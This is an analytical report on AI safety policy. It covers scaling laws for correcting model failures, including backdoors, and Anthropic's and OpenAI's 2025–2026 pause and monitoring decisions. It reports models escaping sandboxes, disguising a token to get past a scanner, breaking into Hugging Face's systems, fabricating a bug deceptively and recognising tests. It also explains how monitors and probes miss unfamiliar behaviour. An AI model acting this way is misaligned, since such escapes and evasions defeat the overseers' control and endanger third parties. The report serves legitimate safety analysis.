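A safety problem can get worse as models grow and still be cheap to correct. In October 2026, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured the cost of correction directly. The single-author preprint reports two main studies whose methods and decision rules Canale registered in advance. For each risk, it models the effort *E* needed to bring a model of size *N* down to a fixed rate of failure as

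*E* = *a* × *N*^*g*.

Effort means computing power for corrective training, and Canale compares it with a budget that grows in proportion to the model. If the exponent *g* is below 1, safety takes up a shrinking share of the budget as the model grows. If *g* is 1, the share stays the same, and if *g* is above 1, the share grows. Canale classified a risk only if the whole confidence interval for *g* lay below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1.

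This threshold matches the one in the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager. In that model, if the safety-tax exponent θ is greater than α/β, a developer has to increase safety spending faster than performance spending to keep safety constant.

Most of the measurements come from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. Canale gave models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters the same kind of corrective training and recorded how much they needed to reach each target. The targets were to cut false answers to 10%, risky answers about the model's own preferences (such as wanting power or resisting shutdown) to 5%, and agreement with a user's stated view to 55%, where 50% was the reference level. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The last row of the table comes from a reanalysis of other researchers'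 data on small spam classifiers, which had to resist at least 90% of attacks.

| Risk | Parameters | Exponent *g* (interval) | Growth of effort relative to model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 0.5–72 billion | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Slower |
| Risky stated preferences | 0.5–72 billion | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Slower |
| Sycophancy | 0.5–72 billion | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
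| Backdoor, trigger known | 0.5–14 billion | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 0.5–14 billion | No estimate possible | Undetermined |
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 7.6 million–2.6 billion | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | Slower |

An exponent of 0.48 means that the largest Qwen model, with 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, needs only about 11 times as much corrective training. No risk was classified as needing corrective training that grows in proportion to model size or faster. Two extra training runs on the largest model lowered the estimated exponent for sycophancy to 0.83, but its classification remained undetermined.

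The encouraging results are weaker for the largest models. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents rise to 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky preferences, and Canale does not rule out that effort grows as fast as model size among the largest. Before correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so larger models also started closer to the target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own rate, the exponent was 0.57 and the verdict changed to undetermined. Both favourable Qwen2.5 results held in a second model family, Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters, although the one for risky preferences depended on the smallest model.

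Without correction, larger models were both more truthful and more sycophantic, as Ren and colleagues had found in 2024. The share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. But there was no clear evidence that the effort needed to correct sycophancy grew faster than model size.

The backdoor results are the most relevant to interpretability. When the person correcting the model knew the trigger, between 128 and 256 training examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Without that knowledge, the backdoor survived training on up to 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. An interpretability method that found such triggers could therefore let developers correct models with far fewer examples, but the study did not test one, and its measure of effort leaves out the work of finding a failure. Canale makes no claim about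 frontier models and warns that a low exponent on a few benchmarks could make people complacent while undetected risks grow faster.

### How interpretability can advance capability

Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency research, which includes interpretability, because it lacked well-established benchmarks. The evidence that interpretability advances capability therefore consists mostly of individual cases.

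The 2024 forum post *a rocket interpretability analogy*, by a writer called plex, gives the general argument. At its peak, the space race took up 4.4% of the US federal budget, which surprised plex until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Plex suspected a similar reason for interpretability's dominance in alignment research, since engineers who can see inside a network can find its inefficiencies and better evaluate ideas for improving it. The post advises researchers to ask who will cite their work, rather than whether they can imagine a way for it to do good.

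Its example is Hyena, a design for language models. Standard models compare every part of a text with every other part, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. Hyena avoids this. Its designers wrote that simple guiding principles and tests from mechanistic interpretability had informed their approach, and they cited Anthropic's research on induction heads. This is good evidence that interpretability influenced the design, but weaker evidence that it advanced capability. A commenter on the post noted that papers introducing a new technique are poor evidence that it works, and was sceptical of this type of design in particular.

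More recent work brings interpretability into training itself. *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a model's internal features as rewards for open-ended tasks, whose answers are hard to check automatically. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small probe to detect reward signals inside a model, and describes earlier methods that let a model learn from internal signals without outside reward. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies interpretability to the training data and to the signal a model learns from. In *intentional design*, Goodfire compares ordinary training to a machine that runs without feedback, and says it is developing ways to steer training as it happens.

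Such methods can improve safety and capability at once. A reward for accurate answers makes a model both more truthful and more useful, and judging by the 2024 correlations, the two effects seem hard to separate. Training a model to score well on a probe also has a safety drawback, because the probe becomes a less independent check. The model may learn to satisfy the probe while keeping the underlying fault.

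Probes can also make deployment cheaper. Companies often screen a model's inputs and outputs with a second large model, which costs money and slows responses. According to Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, probes can do some of this screening with almost no delay. The notes to its episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* say that the Japanese company Rakuten uses interpretability to find personal data in English and Japanese text before the text reaches outside providers. The developers had to train the system on synthetic examples because they could not use real customer data.

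A cheaper filter lets a company serve more users for the same money, which counts as scaling in the broad sense used here, even though it does not make the model more intelligent. Whether this adds risk depends on how well the probe replaces the older filter. Probes trained on one kind of lie did much worse on others, so a probe that matches the older filter on familiar cases may miss more unfamiliar ones than that filter would.

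### How much the spillovers matter

Several commenters on plex's post doubted that commercial value explained much of interpretability's popularity. One argued that researchers choose it because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, which most other alignment research lacks. On this view, the field's limited usefulness for capabilities may even have made funders less willing to support it. Another commenter was sceptical that interpretability received much extra money for its direct commercial value, but thought some investment in it might still be a decent commercial bet.

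Some participants in the discussion also suggested that companies may have an indirect incentive to welcome interpretability projects, which help them train and recruit staff by teaching the skills of an ordinary machine-learning engineer. Others doubted that this was a significant motive at Google DeepMind. Participants also disagreed about whether diffuse influence, such as the way interpretability has shaped how engineers think, could explain generous funding. One commenter thought it a poor explanation, pointing out that companies usually underinvest in benefits that are hard to trace. Another replied that successful companies often make investments that take years to pay off.

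These were informed opinions from 2024, and investors have since put more money into the field. Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Investors evidently expect interpretability to make money, which weakens the argument that it has little commercial appeal. The investment is weaker evidence that interpretability improves capabilities, since customers may pay for monitoring, privacy filters or scientific research as well as for better models.

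Even if safety research does advance capabilities, the effect may be small compared with that of direct capabilities work. A commenter in another forum discussion estimated that investment in capabilities was about 30 times investment in safety. If each dollar of safety research advanced capabilities a third as much as a dollar spent on them directly, all safety research would add only about 1% to capability progress. The one-third is invented for illustration, and an average can hide a rare but important discovery. The same commenter considered safetywashing a bigger problem than capability spillovers. One of the sceptics on plex's post expected interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improves, but was unsure whether it would ever do so more effectively than direct work.

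## What developers' policies and system cards say

A developer's scaling policy is its published rules on which safeguards or evidence it requires before going further, set before the test results are known. If interpretability leads a developer to give up a safety margin, this policy may show the link. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Interpretability was part of a possible condition for building more dangerous models in the first version and is one item in a list of planned work in the latest.

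### The rule of 2023

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic (2023) modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Each higher level required stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to build a model before it had the safeguards for that model's level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

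Anthropic had only a rough idea of what ASL-4 should require. Its sketch included enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and model evaluations to make an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said ASL-4 might depend on solving open research problems, such as using interpretability to show from a model's mechanisms that it was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours.

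A test that finds no hidden goals does not meet the standard for an affirmative case unless the developer can also show that the test would have found any that existed. The policy stated that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally not possible at the time.

A critic could read this rule as a written version of the margin claim, since Anthropic would hold back by default and success in interpretability would help it resume. The company's announcement openly presented the scheme as an incentive for safety progress as well as a limit on risk. But the rule also created the restraint that interpretability was supposed to lift, and many safety researchers would ask a developer to wait for good evidence before proceeding.

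A footnote in the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies had released equally dangerous models. Anthropic's stated reason was that this would encourage a race to the bottom. The one exception was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

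### A margin lost to poor measurement

Anthropic's original policy required tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous. The company was to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed for the tests to trigger with a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that training could continue safely during the evaluations.

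Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped the fixed buffer and extended the longest interval between evaluations from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The company also found that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic thus removed a safety margin for reasons unrelated to better detection. In a review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, but judged that this had posed minimal risk.

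Anthropic kept the phrase "affirmative case" in version 2.0 but changed its meaning. The 2023 sketch for ASL-4 had described an argument about what a dangerous model would choose to do, whereas version 2.0 required an argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability. Interpretability matters much less to an argument about capability. A developer can often show that a model cannot do something by helping it try and seeing it fail, although a model can defeat such a test by deliberately doing badly. To show that a capable model would not misbehave, the developer needs evidence about its goals.

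In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, because it had come to think that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in distinct groups. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

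### Amodei's deadline

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the ideal tool to an MRI scan that would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He thought such scans would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed models at ASL-4.

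He was less sure about the full scan, though he would "bet strongly" on having it within 5 to 10 years. He also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his estimates the systems that most needed the scan might arrive years before it. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had mapped about 3% at most.

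Even success by 2027 would leave a lot of risk. In the earlier example, 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious flaw and an audit wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If the audit catches 60% of the flawed models, it detects "most" problems, but 40 flawed models still pass, along with 855 sound ones. A clean result would then lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to 4.5%, which is useful but would not justify treating the model as safe.

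Amodei also described commercial benefits of interpretability. Companies avoid using AI in some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because they cannot set firm limits on its mistakes. In mortgage assessment, the law requires explanations that current models cannot give. Interpretability could remove both obstacles, and Amodei said that Anthropic would try to use it to gain a commercial advantage. He was openly saying that better understanding should lead to wider deployment. Whether wider deployment would add to total risk depends on whether the explanations are accurate.

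Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei asked for more caution. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He supported export controls on chips partly because a lead of one or two years would let democratic countries use some of that time to make interpretability more reliable before they proceeded. Developers would then be giving up speed to gain safety, which is the reverse of risk compensation. He wanted companies to disclose how they used interpretability before release, but he did not want governments to require interpretability tests yet because it was unclear what a law should specify.

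The essay points to a possibility missing from the four-step chain from detection to risk. A developer might keep scaling because it expects a good detector later, even though no current finding reassures it. Amodei did not make this argument. He thought AI progress was too powerful to stop, so for him the open question was whether understanding would keep up. If he is right, faster interpretability research can hardly do harm in this way. But if developers could slow down, the promise of a future detector might make them less willing to.

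### The end of the pledge

In early 2026, Anthropic still had one rule requiring evidence about its models' goals. It applied to any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, a threshold called AI R&D-4. For such a model, the company would have to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic's summary of the rule named no particular method.

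On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Because of this doubt, it published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, which the threshold rule did not require. It had promised such a report for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

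Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which it presented as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The new version ended the unconditional commitment to pause. According to The Indian Express in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of consensus on US federal regulation.

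In the current policy, Anthropic argues that total risk depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and promote the public benefit. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic commits unconditionally only to its own plans.

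The new reasoning conflicts with the 2023 footnote, which ruled out other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. Both respond to competition between developers. The footnote was meant to prevent a race to the bottom by having the company ignore competitors, while the new policy is based on the assumption that a company that ignores them will lose its influence. The 2023 text made an exception only for extreme emergencies, so it does not support the view that the commitment always depended on what rivals did.

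Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the critics of the change, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, which would make trust and coordination harder in future. He gave the company credit for saying so openly. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

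Anthropic's old promise to pause had effects outside the company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for AI regulation, including laws in California, New York and the European Union. This bears on the image claim because the promise helped to shape how others thought AI companies should behave, and Anthropic then withdrew it before it had forced a long halt. But the company gained standing from the promise to pause, and interpretability was only a small part of it.

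Anthropic did not justify the change by saying that its models had turned out to be safe or that its tools had become good enough to replace the pledge. This is relevant to the margin claim because it is evidence that a developer can abandon a major restraint without a reassuring interpretability result.

Better measurement might even have helped the pledge survive. Mowshowitz reports that, in Anthropic's own review, the old policy had failed to create agreement about how risky particular models were. The current policy says that the company cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards will be enough. Clear evidence of danger might have led more regulators and rivals to support a common pause. If there had been clear evidence of safety instead, the pledge would have been easier for Anthropic to keep, and the company would still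 have gone on scaling, but with better grounds.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Three narrower commitments replaced the pledge. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic uses only for those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have. In the third, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at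 similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Interpretability could affect the first two cases. In the first, where Anthropic is clearly ahead and has stopped, a convincing white-box result could help complete the strong argument and end the delay, as the margin claim predicts. But the delay also ends if a rival catches up, whatever the safety evidence, so a critic would have to find out which happened first to know why it ended. In the second case, a rival's progress in interpretability could prolong Anthropic's delay by raising the standard Anthropic had to meet.

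Outside these cases, the policy lets Anthropic proceed without a strong argument of this kind, although the company says it would strongly consider a pause. It paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If a developer proceeds by default, a test can only hold it back, so version 3.0 on paper made interpretability less likely to enable a dangerous release and more likely to stop one.

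| Version | What it asks for on hidden goals | When Anthropic would pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | For ASL-4, as an early guess, an affirmative case that draws on interpretability | Whenever safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (as of February 2026) | Beyond AI R&D-4, an affirmative case about misaligned goals | Whenever safeguards fall behind |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Alignment assessments that include interpretability, as a company plan; a strong argument, as advice to the industry | If it is clearly ahead, or if its competitors are safer; otherwise at its discretion |

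In version 3.4, Anthropic says that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, the company will carry out systematic alignment assessments that meaningfully incorporate mechanistic interpretability, and will have people try to defeat its auditing methods. Unlike in the 2023 sketch, Anthropic does not specify what results this work must produce before the company goes further.

Anthropic still recommends an affirmative case in its policy's advice to the whole industry. At the same threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic adds that AI systems may by then produce much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate it, so the developer should consider whether it can trust its key evidence. Anthropic says it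 cannot commit to following this advice unilaterally.

In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz concluded that it was a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He wrote that everything depends on trust, because the policy's main standard is a "strong argument" and Anthropic can change the text at any time. He still expected the company to do roughly what it believed was right.

A fixed rule would have been easier for outsiders to check, but it might have required the wrong test. If the 2023 policy had demanded a clean result from sparse autoencoders, for instance, later experiments would have shown this to be a poor test. A flexible standard lets a company drop a method that fails, but it also allows one that is eager to release a model to accept a method that hasn't been shown to be reliable.

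### The argument in the August 2026 risk report

Version 3.0 of the policy introduced risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify continuing despite that risk. These reports come closest to the kind of decision record that could confirm the margin claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August mainly concerned Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims, and none of them names interpretability. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do much serious harm unnoticed. The third is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone's knowledge is "very unlikely". Four arguments support the third claim:

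| Evidence | How unlikely it makes hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
| The processes used to train these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Interpretability contributes to the company's case through the alignment assessment, which also uses tests of behaviour and other methods. The report devotes about six pages to the argument based on this assessment, more than to any of the other three arguments, so the assessment clearly matters to the case. However, none of the four arguments supports the conclusion "very unlikely" by itself.

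Suppose, for illustration, that the other three arguments leave a 4% chance of hidden misalignment, and that the alignment assessment lowers it to 1%. A company that tolerates a 2% chance needs the assessment to proceed, while one that tolerates 5% would have proceeded anyway. Whether the first company also needs interpretability depends on how far behavioural tests alone would lower the chance. It could proceed without interpretability if those tests would lower the chance to 1.5%, but not if they would lower it only to 3%.

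The four arguments are also less independent than a list suggests. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only to the extent that their problems would have been noticed. If the same methods missed the same kind of flaw in several generations of models, each apparently clean record would make the company more confident in the next model. An audit method that misses the flaw could then support two of the arguments, through its findings about the new model and through the company's past experience.

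The report relies on detection much more for some dangers than for others. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It does not claim that such misalignment is absent, and lists as a limitation that it may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. That caution fits the experiments, in which behaviour tied to an unknown trigger was especially hard to find or remove.

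The safeguards include monitoring how Anthropic's own staff and systems use the models, isolating training and testing environments, and reviewing code changes. They remain in place whether or not an audit finds anything, so in this part of the argument a clean audit has not replaced the safety margins.

According to the report, however, the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if misalignment did pervade a model's behaviour. The company relies mainly on its belief that no such misalignment exists. Overestimating what the alignment assessment can detect would therefore do the most damage in this case, because the safeguards are weakest against it.

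Anthropic says the argument could fail if models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, change their behaviour suddenly with scale, or recognise tests more often than it thinks. Interpretability can help with the problem of models recognising tests, as it did in the blackmail test of Sonnet 4.5. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This is a useful check if Claude is honest, but Anthropic warns in its own policy about relying on AI systems for such analysis.

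### Findings beside decisions

The published findings on particular models do not show a pattern of clean white-box results leading to releases. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the Jacobian lens pointed to deception when the model fabricated a software bug. Anthropic released the model despite this finding. The later announcement that Opus 4.6 remained below AI R&D-4 was about the model's capabilities and did not mention the finding.

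Mythos 5 fits the critics' account better, since Anthropic widened access after a reassuring assessment. But the company had withheld the model's predecessor because of concerns about cyberattacks, not deception.

| Model | White-box evidence | Anthropic's judgement | Given as a reason to go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Internal words pointed to deception in one task | Below AI R&D-4, though increasingly hard to rule out | Not mentioned in the threshold decision |
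| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Contributed to the alignment assessment | Little misaligned behaviour, but some reckless actions | Offered as reassurance; no evidence that it decided the release |
| Mythos 5 and Model 2 (August 2026) | No separate claim | Hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely | The wider alignment assessment is one of four supporting arguments |

The strongest link is in the last row, and it depends on the alignment assessment as a whole. Mentioning an interpretability result shows that the company considered the result worth publishing. To show that the result was decisive, a document would have to indicate what the company would have done without it, and none of these documents does.

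### The threshold that Anthropic crossed

The most important judgement in Anthropic's documents from late 2026 was about capability. The company's plan to include interpretability in systematic assessments is tied to the threshold for automated AI research, so it matters when a model or the company crosses that threshold.

One way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In the policy's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and wrote that it had been difficult to apply.

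METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's reasoning about this threshold with access to a private version of the August report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, but that METR as a group believed the company's rate of improvement had doubled within a year.

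Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

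Here Anthropic's published estimate of danger went up, the opposite of what the second step of the margin claim describes. Interpretability did not cause the change. Even with the higher estimate, Anthropic is committed to delay only if it also has evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, or that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures. Under its early 2026 policy, crossing even the lower threshold would have required the company to make an affirmative case about its models' goals.

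### Who sees the reasons

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then send the decision, the report and internal reviewers' comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

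The policy requires Anthropic to publish the report but not the internal comments, which would be the best evidence on the margin claim. They might show that an interpretability team warned against relying on its results, or that an executive treated a clean result as permission to proceed. They might equally show that nobody gave the result much weight. At least 200 employees receive the full report. Before July 2026, the policy promised it to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

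Outside reviewers see more than the public does, but there are limits on what they can repeat. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review, and NDTV reports that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of how much development had accelerated. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. The review covered the section on automated research, so it did not test the argument that the alignment assessment makes hidden misalignment unlikely.

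The policy would allow such a test. It calls for a full outside review when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers have to judge whether the company's reasoning is sound and say where they disagree. A reviewer with access to the internal comments could ask what the estimate of hidden misalignment would have been without the white-box results, and whether Anthropic would still have gone ahead.

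## What happened to safety margins in 2025 and 2026

Decisions to pause, restart, restrict or release are the most direct evidence on whether developers drop safety margins because a detector has reassured them. Nearly all the publicly known decisions date from 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training that August, which Fortune (2026) described as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. By that account, OpenAI had no pause to lift in 2025, so that year offers few cases apart from the changes to Anthropic's scaling policy.

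### OpenAI's long-running model

In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI staff used an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it also kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a test in which the model was told to post its results only on Slack, although the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using an authentication token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

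OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows all of the model's actions in sequence and can pause a session. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access after this test.

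One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out. The severity would have depended on what else was running there.

The sequence fits the third step of the margin claim, since a detector did well in a test and OpenAI then lifted a restriction. But OpenAI relied on monitoring actions and does not mention interpretability. The case is also weak evidence on whether total risk stayed the same or rose. As with every restart in 2026, it can be compared with either the pause or the period before the pause. OpenAI had removed a margin that existed during the pause, but staff had the same kind of limited access as before it, with more safeguards.

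OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. In the same month, the public learned that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its main training runs. It did not cover every use of a model with tools, so a good record in monitored use was not evidence about the rest. OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted a research prototype involved in the attack and cut off researchers' access to it. These steps added a safety margin.

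### The restart of 28 August

OpenAI's response to the attack is where interpretability comes closest to a decision about scaling. The company stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided for each type of work whether it could resume. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

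OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company now requires. In the first stage, activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces. These classifiers are probes as this report defines them, so this stage is white-box. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

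OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company required the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. A white-box detector therefore seems to have been one of the conditions for resuming the company's largest run.

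This is the best example for critics in the public record, but it differs from their argument in one respect. The classifiers were meant as an alarm during upcoming training, alongside stronger isolation from the internet and other systems. OpenAI did not say it had already used them to check the model and found nothing wrong. An alarm can justify going ahead even if it gives the developer no information about the model's goals.

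The design also makes the white-box stage important, because the investigators examine only the cases that its classifiers pass on. If the classifiers caught 80% of dangerous episodes and the investigators recognised 95% of those, the system would catch 76%. Perfect investigators would raise that only to 80%. Probes in the earlier experiments did much worse on unfamiliar lies than on familiar ones, and training a more capable model may well produce unfamiliar behaviour.

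Without cheap classifiers, OpenAI would probably have had to check only a sample of the activity, pay much more for monitoring, or wait. Whether interpretability added risk depends on which of these it would have chosen.

### The release of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting the large training run for future versions of the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company had trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors in its largest training run so far. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step.

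Capability tests led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to give only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities at first. The company then decided that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI had added activation classifiers for cyber misuse with GPT-5.6 and built on that system for Astra, so some of these safeguards examine the model's internals. They are meant to stop users from misusing the model and do not show whether it has hidden goals.

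OpenAI relied on behavioural tests for evidence about the model's own conduct. One test gave agents very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them 56% of the time, and Astra never did. In its launch post, OpenAI gave 48% and 0% for a test that it described in similar terms. Zero attempts is reassuring, but even 100 trials without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A model that recognises a trap may also behave better in the test than outside it.

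According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), Astra does more of its thinking in a form that people cannot follow. This weakens chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the methods used to oversee the model, although OpenAI had announced additional monitoring of this kind for Astra. Some experts quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, feared that the design would hasten the day when humans can no longer monitor AI agents' reasoning. The design was meant to improve efficiency, so this safety margin shrank for a reason other than a reassuring test result. Good white-box tools could make developers more willing to give up readable reasoning, though that is speculation.

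### The September escape

OpenAI's new precautions soon failed in part. On about 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack as insufficient.

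Detection worked here, but the response failed. A developer that is reassured by fast detection also needs a reliable way to act on what it detects, which no improvement in interpretability provides.

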